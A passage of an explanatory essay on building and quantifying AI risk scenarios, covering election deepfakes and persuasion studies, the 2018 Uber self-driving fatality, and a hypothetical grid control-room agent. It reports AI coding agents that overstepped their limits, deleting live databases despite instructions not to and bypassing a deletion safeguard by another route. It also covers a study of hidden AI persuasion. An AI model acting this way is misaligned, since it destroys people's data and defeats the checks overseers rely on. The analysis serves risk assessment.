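This has two minimal cut sets, C·U·T and C·U·A, and a probability of 0.19%. That is about a hundredth of the estimate in the top row, though the four events and their probabilities are the same. Touzet and colleagues offered the tree only to illustrate a technique and put no numbers on it. Anyone who did would first need to settle how the events combine.

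### Adding the voters

The corrected tree still ends when the fakes reach voters. Those voters may not believe the fakes, or may believe them and still vote as planned. Even if some change their votes, the race may not be close enough for those votes to change the result. "Destabilizes" is also too vague to count how often it happens, so the version below has a narrower top event.

Another problem is that U assumes a fake works only on people who do not recognise it. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports a warning from Travis Ridout, a political scientist who helps run the Wesleyan Media Project, that an ad's false claims may influence voters even when they know AI made it. Fake footage can also carry true words. In March 2026, according to PolitiFact (2026), the Republican party's Senate campaign committee published an ad in which an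 AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, read out posts that the real Talarico had written. The tree therefore needs to separate belief in the footage from belief in the claim:

- A false video changes who wins an election. This needs all of the following (AND):
  - **C**: somebody makes a convincing video that contains a false claim
  - **U**: nobody removes or corrects it in time
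  - The video reaches many voters. Either route is enough (OR):
    - **T**: somebody pays to target them
    - **A**: a platform's algorithm recommends it
  - Voters accept the claim. Either reason is enough (OR):
    - **R**: they think the footage is real
    - **K**: they know it is AI-generated but believe the claim anyway
  - **V**: some of them change their vote or stay at home
  - **M**: the margin is small enough for those votes to decide the result

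As a formula:

Top event = C · U · (T + A) · (R + K) · V · M

The tree has four minimal cut sets of six events each, one for each combination of route and reason. A "made with AI" label can block the two that contain R but not the two that contain K, because the voters in those already know the content was made with AI.

The invented scenario below follows one of the four, C·U·A·R·V·M.

1. Hazard and initiating event: Video generators can imitate a real person speaking. On the Saturday evening before a Tuesday election for mayor, an anonymous account posts a clip in which one of the two candidates seems to withdraw because of illness.
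2. Preconditions: The race is almost tied. Without the clip, she would win by 100,100 votes to 100,000. She spent a night in hospital a month earlier, so the story is plausible. The platform relies on its users to write corrections.
3. Intermediate events: The platform's algorithm recommends the clip, and 50,000 of her supporters see it. A tenth of them (5,000) believe it and see no correction before election day. A tenth of those (500) stay at home.
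4. Barriers: A commercial video generator might have refused to imitate her, but the clip's maker used an open model on a private computer. The platform's detection software passes the clip. Users add a correction on Monday, after most people have seen it. Her denial on the local news works better and convinces most of the supporters who see it.
5. Harm: Five hundred people miss their chance to vote because of a lie. She loses by 400 votes, and the city gets a mayor whom fewer people wanted.

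If she had been on course to win by 2,000 votes, the clip would have kept the same 500 people at home and she would still have become mayor.

### Can people and software spot the fake?

The clip resembles those that Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues made to test detection in *DF26* (2026). They used seven recent video models to generate 2,420 five-second videos, each of one person speaking, and collected 271 real ones for comparison. Viewers correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76% of the real videos. Viewers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other recent deepfake collections. The videos had no sound, so viewers could not notice a strange voice or words that did not match the lips.

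How somebody makes a fake also affects how easily people spot it. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 36 clips of historical scenes, films and nature. They recognised 43% of the videos generated from a written description but 79% of those that animated an existing image. Somebody imitating a real candidate would probably start from a photograph, so the clip may be easier to spot than the figures for speakers suggest. Still pictures, like the one of the bridge, are also hard to judge. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people classified deliberately difficult images correctly only 54% of the time.

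These experiments all asked people to look for fakes. Someone scrolling on a phone has less reason to be suspicious, but can read other people's comments. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) criticises earlier research for testing people in isolation, and studies a Reddit forum whose members examine suspicious media together. In the mayoral scenario, viewers also have reason to doubt the clip, whatever its quality, because the candidate is on the news saying she is still running.

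Detection software does no better than viewers. Shykula and colleagues scored nine detectors by how often each would rate a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real video, so guessing would score 50%. The detectors scored 44% to 70% on the new videos, compared with 76% to 94% on one of the other collections of deepfakes. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) reports a similar drop on more than 50,000 clips, including some from TikTok and YouTube.

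False alarms make these detectors even less useful. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) tested twelve image detectors on recent AI-generated pictures. With each detector set to wrongly flag 5% of real pictures, the best caught 13.5% of the fakes. Suppose a platform used that detector to check a million pictures, 1,000 of them fake. It would catch 135 fakes and wrongly flag about 50,000 real pictures, so only about one in 370 flagged pictures would be fake. Platforms may have better detectors of their own, but an author should ask for evidence before giving this barrier a low failure rate.

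Chatbots can reinforce misinformation when people use them to check it. After an attack on a train at Huntingdon in November 2025, users asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, about a picture of an injured man. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025) reports that Grok said the AI-generated image appeared genuine, while Google's picture-search tool wrongly traced it to a BBC report. A voter who checks a fake image with a chatbot could likewise become more confident that it is real.

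Labeling depends mostly on the honesty of whoever makes the video. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* counted 28 US states with laws on AI in political ads, most of which require disclosure, but no federal rule. A disclosure law may influence a campaign that signs its ads, but an anonymous account can ignore it. Meta and X label some AI content but, according to the same article, have replaced professional fact-checking with notes from users.

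Warnings may help people resist persuasion by an AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning shown to some participants immediately before they talked to an AI that tried to change their views. The warning gave them some protection compared with participants who did not see it. The setting is different for a voter, who may see a false clip long before any correction appears.

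### Does it reach people, and does it move them?

Experiments in which people talk to a persuasive chatbot usually find large effects, but they guarantee that the conversation happens. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without that guarantee in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an AI assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the assistant began arguing against some users' existing views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was meant to raise the subject only when it fit naturally into a conversation.

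Such openings were rare. After five weeks, only a third of this group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, which raised the figure to 60% by the end of the eight weeks. The other 40% never saw one, although the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

The hidden persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). In a separate group, support moved by 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. An author who used the 21-point figure to estimate the effect of a hidden campaign would overstate it about twentyfold.

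Changing people's opinions is also different from changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both in two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. After talking with an AI for about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address. The share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in a comparison group in one experiment and 19.7 points higher in the other. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

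For event V, an author therefore cannot assume that a fixed fraction of the voters who changed their minds will change their votes. The finding also makes a scenario about turnout more plausible, since a campaign might find it easier to influence whether its supporters vote than to convert its opponents. But signing a petition takes little effort, and neither experiment tested whether AI could keep somebody from voting.

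The "personalised" part of Touzet and colleagues' event C has weaker support. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Personalising the arguments had a smaller effect. This does not rule out event T, because choosing who sees a message is different from tailoring what it says. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a campaign could spread falsehoods just by choosing the most persuasive chatbot.

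None of these experiments showed people a false video of a candidate and then recorded how they voted. The one-in-ten figures used for two steps in the mayoral scenario are guesses that the research does not contradict.

### The 2026 midterms

The US elections of November 2026 provided much evidence about the early steps of this scenario. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 level, and that 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. One ad for Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender.

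These totals do not measure deception. Rogelberg reports that the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 videos by 11 October, some of which used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake. The count also misses AI ads that nobody notices. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) explains that the project finds AI ads through news reports, disclaimers and its researchers' own viewing. In September, 69% of the ads it had found carried no disclaimer.

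The midterms show that campaigns can make such videos (C) and will pay to distribute them (T), usually without a label. The spending figures don't measure how many voters believed a false claim or voted differently because of it.

### Where does the harm lie?

The mayoral scenario could end at any of four points, each with its own unit of harm:

| Harm | Size | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
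| Exposure | 50,000 people see the clip | The platform |
| False belief | 5,000 people believe it | A polling company |
| Changed behaviour | 500 people stay at home | Researchers, with difficulty |
| Damage to an institution | The wrong candidate becomes mayor | Probably nobody |

Exposure is the easiest harm to count, but counting it treats a person who laughed at the clip the same as one who lost a vote. The case for ending the scenario at false belief is stronger, since a lie arguably wrongs the people it deceives even if they vote as they had planned. Changed behaviour is closer to what most people fear. Damage to the institution is the most serious of these harms and the hardest to prove, because a recount would find 99,600 genuine votes for the losing candidate and no sign of the missing 500.

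The 272 specialists surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* placed false or misleading information among the five AI risks likely to do the most severe harm over five years. The survey defines this risk mainly by the inaccurate beliefs it produces. It lists two related risks separately: the loss of a shared reality, which weakens social cohesion and politics, and large-scale influence campaigns, which aim to manipulate opinion and behaviour. A scenario that uses one of the survey's severity ratings should end in the kind of harm that rating covers.

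For an election office, lost votes are probably the best place to end the scenario, because the office can help prevent them, for instance by texting voters that both candidates are still running. A platform might prefer to end at false belief, which it can directly affect by issuing corrections. Ridout also worries about voters who decide to believe nothing. That loss of trust builds up from many sources, so it does not fit this chain, which has a single start.

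### Small effects and rare cases

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive chatbots pose to democracy. A company that wanted to persuade many people would have to argue openly, which regulators could restrict more easily and customers would be more likely to resent.

The estimated effect could matter in a close race. If a million people vote and 1% of them switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 20,000 votes. But the true effect could be zero, and the calculation assumes that every voter uses the same assistant as heavily as the paid participants did.

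Other people worry more about a single fake at the right moment. *How AI hoaxes could move markets*, which Oxley wrote after the Lancaster case, notes that people tend to picture disinformation as long political campaigns and argues that the fake bridge picture indicated a new kind of threat. The average effect on opinion is a poor measure of the harm from such a hoax. The picture could disrupt trains without changing Network Rail's general views about bridges, even if most people who saw it didn't believe it.

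The evidence for this view is much thinner. Lancaster is one case, and the hoax there caused a delay of about 90 minutes. Hoaxes that fool nobody mostly stay out of the news, so collecting successful examples cannot show how often hoaxes succeed. A scenario's author has good reason to assume that a slow campaign will have small effects unless there is evidence of heavy exposure. The effects of a sudden hoax depend more on who has to act before they can check it and how long checking takes.

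A hoaxer can also release a clip too late. If the false clip of the candidate appeared on Tuesday morning instead of Saturday evening, she would have only hours to deny it, but it would have just as little time to spread, and many of her supporters might already have voted.

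## What does a scenario of critical-system failure look like?

Software that controls a machine can do harm without persuading anyone first, as a false picture must, so the whole chain from hazard to harm may take only seconds. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, 5.6 seconds after its radar first detected her.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on the car's data and on video of the person in the driver's seat. The software is now more than eight years old, and another developer has since acquired the Uber unit that built it, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. But the record is detailed enough to fill in all five parts of a scenario.

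### Six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

1. Hazard and initiating event: The software does not allow for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk. A 49-year-old woman does so, pushing a bicycle, as the car approaches at about 44 mph.
2. Preconditions: It is dark, but the street lights are on. Brickwork on the median beside the crash site looks like a footpath. The woman has taken methamphetamine, which may affect her judgement. Uber tests with one operator per car, and this operator has completed the route 73 times.
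3. Intermediate events: The software detects the woman but keeps changing its classification of her. The operator is streaming a television show on her phone and looks down for five of the last six seconds.
4. Barriers: Uber's software holds back from emergency braking. The Volvo's own automatic braking is off. The operator looks up too late.
5. Harm: The car hits the woman at 39 mph, and she dies at the scene.

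The third part needs more detail, because "the software failed to see her" would be wrong. These are the main changes in its data, next to what the operator was doing:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Looking down |
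| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Looking down |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | – | – | Turns the wheel |

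Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It predicted that a vehicle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. The system reported no sensor faults during the trip, so a scenario that listed sensor failure as the cause would send engineers to the wrong component. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes.

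By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, the software waited one second in such emergencies to recheck the danger or let the operator take over. It sounded no alarm when the wait began. After that second, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the braking limit. The design then called for an alarm and a gentle slowdown, since Uber had not programmed the car to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

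### The barriers that Uber removed

Uber could have had at least five barriers between the software's mistake and the woman's death:

| Barrier | State that evening |
|---|---|
| Emergency braking by Uber's software | Delayed for one second, then limited to a gentle slowdown |
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking | Off whenever Uber's software was driving |
| The operator | Watching her phone |
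| A second operator | Uber had dropped the role the previous autumn |
| Checks of the video from inside the car | Rare, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's |

Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own system switched on. In 17 of them the car missed her, because braking slowed it enough for her to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. But the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the system's pedestrian function worked only up to 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed at the time. A British research centre's track test gave the results some support, as a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

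Uber had reasons for each decision. It disabled Volvo's system because its own radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes had no way to prioritize between commands from two systems. It removed the second operator because a new tablet had simplified the job of noting unusual events, and using one person per car let it test more cars. But the braking delay, the disabled Volvo system and the smaller crew all left more to the remaining operator, who was supposed to watch the road for hours while the car drove itself. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, but this operator was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

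The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. A scenario writer who copied only the probable cause would suggest stricter rules about phones, though Uber already had rules about them. A writer who followed the full chain of events would find several other fixes. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, left Volvo's braking on, removed the one-second delay and drove no faster than 25 mph. It could leave the braking on because changing the radar frequency had solved the interference.

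### Agents with access to live systems

In more recent cases, AI agents have deleted data or interrupted services. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane*, an AI coding agent took about nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said the agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had been given written instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked.

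PocketOS kept its database with a hosting company, Railway. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's computer. Crane's post, quoted by The Daily WTF, says PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains and did not know it could delete data. Railway agrees that its process for creating tokens did not make it obvious which level of access to choose. Railway also gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but only if they made it through its website. The agent sent its command through a programming interface that deleted the data at once. Railway has since added the delay there too.

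About 30 hours of disruption is better supported as the final harm than permanent data loss. Crane at first believed that the backups had been deleted along with the database, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss". Railway says the backups only appeared to be unavailable and that it recovered all of the data. A scenario based only on the first reports would therefore overstate the harm.

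In the second case, accounts differ on which link in the chain to blame. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an interruption to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending. Reuters relays a Financial Times report that engineers had let Amazon's AI agent, Kiro, make some changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to GeekWire, Amazon blamed a misconfigured access role and said the same problem could occur with any tool or with manual work. The Stack adds that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected.

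These two explanations are compatible because the broad permissions are a precondition for the deletion event. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but a scenario also depends on how likely a person would be to do so. Abdelwahab argues that people know which systems keep a business running, while agents often do not.

Both public records have gaps:

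| Part | PocketOS | AWS Cost Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | Mostly blank: the agent was trying to fix "something unrelated" | Mostly blank: engineers allowed "certain changes" |
| Preconditions | A token with access to the whole account | A role with permissions that were too broad |
| Intermediate events | The agent finds the token and deletes the database; the user's actions are blank | The agent deletes the environment, according to the Financial Times |
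| Barriers | Written instructions fail; Railway recovers the data | Amazon adds peer review afterwards; what stood in the way before is unclear |
| Harm | About 30 hours of disruption, with no figure from Railway for people or money | 13 hours, according to the Financial Times; Amazon says no customers contacted it about the problem |

The most serious gap is the lack of information about what people did. In Tempe, investigators could count 23 glances at the phone in the last three minutes. By contrast, Railway does not say in its account whether anyone at PocketOS was watching the agent, although nine seconds would have been too short for most people to stop it. Amazon describes its new barrier as "mandatory peer review for production access", but The Stack points out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents. Such gaps also limit methods that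 build on press coverage, such as the one in *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis* (Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2026), which turns news about AI incidents into risk models.

In other reported cases, an agent's access to live systems also made the failure possible. In July 2025, the chief executive of the coding company Replit acknowledged that its agent had deleted live data and said this "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). More recently, an agent with access to a production server deleted a finished television season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

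AI can also contribute to an outage without acting on the system that fails. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that IT teams have been hurrying to fix security flaws that AI found, and that some of their patches caused outages. Testing each patch before installing it might prevent such outages, but limiting an agent's access would not.

### An agent in an electricity control room

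*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal to let AI agents respond first when software breaks and call a person only if the agents cannot fix the problem. Hochstein compares this to automating a control system, since the job is to take actions that keep the system healthy. The invented scenario below applies the idea to a physical system.

Three power lines, A, B and C, supply a city. Each can safely carry 400 megawatts (MW). The city needs 600 MW this evening, so it can manage with two lines but not with one.

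1. Hazard and initiating event: An AI agent switches lines off and on for maintenance, using a schedule that is sometimes out of date. At 5 p.m. it orders line B off for planned work. The schedule shows line C back in service, but the repair is running late and line C is still off.
2. Preconditions: The agent can send switching orders without approval. Demand is too high for one line.
3. Intermediate events: Line B goes off, and line A has to carry all 600 MW. It heats up and begins to sag towards the trees below. The control room has about ten minutes to reconnect line B.
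4. Barriers: A limit check calculates the load on every line before an order takes effect, and rejects any order that would overload one. The human operator can reconnect line B. If line A stays overloaded, protective equipment disconnects a third of the city, which brings the load down to 400 MW.
5. Harm: People lose electricity, and some of them depend on it to stay alive.

The agent's order would have been safe if the schedule had been correct. As in Tempe, no component has to break. An event tree for the order has four paths:

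| Path | Limit check rejects the order? | Operator reconnects line B in time? | Protective equipment works? | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | – | – | Near miss: line B stays on |
| 2 | No | Yes | – | Near miss: line A overheats for a few minutes |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 100,000 homes lose power for an hour |
| 4 | No | No | No | Line A fails, and all 300,000 homes lose power for nine hours |

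Multiplying homes by hours gives 100,000 home-hours without power on path 3 and 2.7 million on path 4, 27 times as many. The difference in harm to people could be even greater, because someone who uses a breathing machine at home may have a battery that lasts one hour but probably not nine. A grid company could therefore count home-hours for most purposes but should list deaths separately.

Nobody loses power on paths 1 and 2, so the control room might not investigate them. It should, because the schedule is still wrong and the agent could make the same mistake the next day, perhaps when demand is higher.

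### Making the barriers hold

The limit check could be useless if it uses the agent's maintenance schedule. It would treat line C as carrying power and accept the order, as the hospital's pharmacy software did with the wrong weight. A check that measures the current in each line would detect that line C was carrying none.

The tree also assumes that the agent stops after a rejection. Abdelwahab warns that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, and the PocketOS agent bypassed the 48-hour delay by using another route. In the control room, an agent might find a maintenance login that the limit check does not cover. Adding the question "Does the agent accept the rejection?" gives the tree three more paths, which end the same way as paths 2, 3 and 4. The grid company can prevent these paths by placing the check at the switches, where every order has to pass through it.

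False alarms are another threat to the limit check, because staff may be tempted to switch it off if it often rejects harmless orders. Uber's one-second braking delay came from a similar worry about false alarms. A test of the check should therefore include correct orders as well as wrong ones.

The operator's chances of preventing a power cut depend on what appears on the screen. If the alarm reads only "line A overloaded", the operator has to find out that the agent has just switched off line B. Before reconnecting line B, the operator also has to check that no repair crew has started work on it, because reconnecting it could electrocute somebody. Ten minutes is much longer than the second or so that Uber's operator had after looking up, but phone calls to a crew could use up most of it.

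Following official guidance would change the second part of the scenario. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and several partner agencies published principles for using AI in industrial control systems. They advise companies to keep people involved in critical decisions and to make sure equipment can keep operating safely if the AI fails. Requiring approval for the agent's order would add a barrier at the start of the tree, because the operator would see the order before line B went off. But the operator might check the same out-of-date schedule and approve the order, so the approval screen should show which lines are carrying power and the agent's reasons for the order.

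The company also needs a way to run the grid without the agent. Turning the agent off does not reconnect line B, so staff must still know how to do the switching themselves.

### When somebody causes the failure on purpose

The control-room accident has no attacker. Touzet and colleagues sketch a deliberate version in their example of an event tree. It starts when a developer releases an advanced model that can create convincing phishing schemes, without sufficient safeguards. Three questions follow:

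- Does somebody adapt the model for cyberattacks?
- If so, can existing defences detect the new method?
- If not, does the attack compromise critical national infrastructure?

The possible outcomes include "Minor disruption" and "Widespread power grid failure". As a risk scenario for a grid company, the example skips most of the steps that the company could influence:

| Step | In the published tree? |
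|---|---|
| A developer releases the model | Yes |
| An attacker adapts it | Yes |
| The attacker chooses a grid company and sends its staff a message | No |
| The company's defences miss the message | Yes |
| An employee gives away a password | No |
| The attacker gets from the office network to the control system | Partly, as "compromised" |
| The attacker works out which switching order would do damage | No |
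| The attacker sends the order | No |
| The limit check, the operator and the protective equipment fail | No |
| A large area loses power | Yes, but not for how many people or how long |

Leaving out these steps makes grid failure seem to follow more directly from the model's release than it does. Someone who has entered a control system may not understand the grid well enough to cause a power cut, and the grid company may notice the intrusion first. The second question also skips a step. After an attack is detected, someone still has to read the alert and block the attacker.

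The tree also makes it hard to judge what the AI contributes. The only ability it states for the model is creating phishing schemes, which helps with the message and the stolen password. The model would need other abilities, which the tree does not mention, to help an attacker cross into the control system or choose a damaging command. A developer who tested only the model's phishing could not estimate those later steps from the result.

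Once the attacker sends the order, the chain joins the control-room tree, where the barriers are the same but less dependable. In the accident, an unlucky delay means that line B goes off while line C is under repair. An attacker can wait for such a moment, send orders to several lines at once, or disable the operator's alarms first. Touzet and colleagues also say that analysts should not treat repeated attempts as independent, because attackers learn from their failures. A limit check that stops the first bad order may therefore be less likely to stop the hundredth.

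A grid company that can afford only one improvement has to consider both trees. Phishing training does not fix an out-of-date schedule, and requiring the operator to approve the agent's orders does not stop an attacker who has stolen the operator's password. A limit check at the switches, based on live measurements, could stop a harmful order from either source, provided the attacker cannot change the measurements.

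## How are numbers put on the chain?

The event tree for the control room showed four ways in which a wrong switching order could end, but not how often each would happen. To estimate that, an analyst starts with the yearly frequency of the initiating event and multiplies it by the probability of each later step:

F(harm) = F(initiating event) × P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

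F is frequency per year, P is probability, and the vertical bar means "given". Each step's probability is conditional, so it applies only to the cases that have reached that step. The analyst reports the result next to the size of the harm.

### The control room in figures

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the grid company now requires a person to approve the agent's orders, but staff switch the requirement off half the time because it slows them down.

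| Step | Figure | Cases left per year |
|---|---|---|
| The agent issues a wrong order | 4 a year | 4 |
| Approval is off | 0.5 | 2 |
| The limit check fails to reject the order | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The operator misses the error and does not reconnect line B in time | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| The protective equipment fails | 0.02 | 0.0012 |

A nine-hour blackout of the whole city therefore happens 0.0012 times a year, or about once in 830 years. The chance is about 1 in 830 every year, so it could happen as soon as tomorrow.

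The calculation assumes that approval, when it is on, stops every wrong order. If the people approving orders missed a fifth of the wrong ones, 2.4 a year would reach the limit check instead of 2, and blackouts would be a fifth more frequent.

The operator's 0.3 probability of missing a wrong order could cause a larger error. Suppose it comes from drills in which operators face every kind of wrong order. In real operation, they only have to catch the orders that the limit check has passed, and these may be harder to spot. If the operator misses 0.8 of them, the result is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.0032 a year, or about once in 310 years. The equipment and staff are the same in both calculations, but the first used the wrong probability for the operator's step.

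At one site, few people would notice the difference between a city-wide blackout every 830 years on average and one every 310. Across 500 similar control rooms, those rates would produce 0.6 and 1.6 blackouts a year.

### Why one product is not enough

If the operator misses the error but the protective equipment works, the outage is milder, and 100,000 homes lose power for an hour. With the original 0.3, this happens 0.06 × 0.98 = 0.0588 times a year.

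Multiplying each frequency by its damage and adding the results gives one figure for the city:

- Partial blackouts: 0.0588 × 100,000 = 5,880 home-hours a year
- City-wide blackouts: 0.0012 × 2,700,000 = 3,240 home-hours a year
- Total: 9,120 home-hours a year

If a second city had protective equipment that never failed but had partial blackouts 0.0912 times a year, its total would also be 9,120 home-hours. A hospital whose emergency generator has fuel for six hours would be much better off in the second city, but the totals don't show that difference.

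Kaplan and Garrick avoid this problem with a risk curve. The analyst lists the outcomes from mildest to worst, then adds up their frequencies from the bottom of the list. Each point on the curve shows how often damage of at least that size occurs:

| Damage of at least | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 home-hours | 0.06 a year (once in 17 years) | 0.0912 a year (once in 11 years) |
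| 2.7 million home-hours | 0.0012 a year (once in 830 years) | Never |

The second city has more blackouts but the first has worse ones, so their curves cross on a graph and neither city simply has the greater risk. Kaplan and Garrick accept that an analyst can reduce a curve to a single number, for instance by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, but they warn that this loses a great deal of information.

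### Three-point estimates and Monte Carlo simulation

Nobody would really know that the limit check fails exactly one time in ten. In a three-point estimate, an expert gives a best guess together with the lowest and highest plausible values. For the control room, the estimates might be:

| Factor | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders a year | 2 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
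| Share of time approval is off | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Limit check fails | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Operator misses the error | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| Protective equipment fails | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The means come from the PERT distribution, a lopsided curve that peaks at the best guess. Its mean is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6.

Multiplying all the lowest values gives a city-wide blackout once in 33,000 years, and multiplying all the highest gives one every four years. This range is too wide to be useful, because all five factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once. Monte Carlo simulation produces a more realistic range. A computer draws a random value for each factor, favouring values near the best guess, and multiplies them. It then repeats this thousands of times. Three draws might look like this:

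| Draw | Wrong orders | Approval off | Check fails | Operator misses | Protection fails | Blackouts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |

After enough draws, the average settles at the product of the five means, which is 0.0039 a year, or about once in 250 years. This is more than three times the product of the best guesses, because most of the ranges stretch further above the best guess than below it.

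The ranges also show where better evidence would help most. The highest value for the limit check is nine times the lowest, while the highest value for approval is little more than twice the lowest, so the company would learn more from testing the limit check than from auditing how often staff switch approval off.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, which is how often something would happen over many repetitions, from probability, which is how confident somebody is. The spread of Monte Carlo results shows how unsure the analyst is about the blackout's frequency. To include that uncertainty, Kaplan and Garrick replace the single risk curve with a family of curves. For example, the analyst is 90% confident that damage of each size is no more frequent than the 90% curve shows.

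Monte Carlo simulation cannot correct a mistake in the chain. If the computer draws the operator's failure rate from the drills, all of its thousands of results contain the same error.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram that makes such connections explicit. Each node stands for something uncertain, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probability of the second.

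Suppose the limit check and the operator's screen both rely on the same measurements from the power lines, and that these are out of date for a fifth of the agent's wrong orders. The network then has a node for the measurements, with one arrow to the limit check and another to the operator:

| | Measurements up to date (80%) | Measurements out of date (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit check fails | 0 | 0.5 |
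| Operator misses the error | 0.175 | 0.8 |

On average, the check still fails 10% of the time and the operator 30%, as before. But both fail in 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8% of cases, while multiplying the two averages would have given only 3%. The operator misses 80% of the errors that get past the check because the two share measurements. With two unapproved orders a year and protective equipment that fails 2% of the time, the network gives 0.0032 blackouts a year.

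The company can also update the network's probabilities as it gets new evidence. If an engineer reports that the measurements are out of date, the chance that the next unapproved wrong order blacks out the city rises from 0.16% to 0.8%. It can use the network to infer causes from effects too. If an operator misses a wrong order in a drill, the probability that the measurements were out of date rises from 20% to 53% (0.16 out of 0.30).

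This backward step uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Kaplan and Garrick recommended it for estimating how often something fails at a particular power plant. An analyst bases a first estimate on general engineering knowledge and the records of similar plants, then adjusts it as the plant builds up its own record.

### Six steps from a benchmark score to a risk

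The control room's figures could come partly from maintenance records and drills. For a new AI model there may be no records at all, so Murray and colleagues estimate its effect from test scores. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
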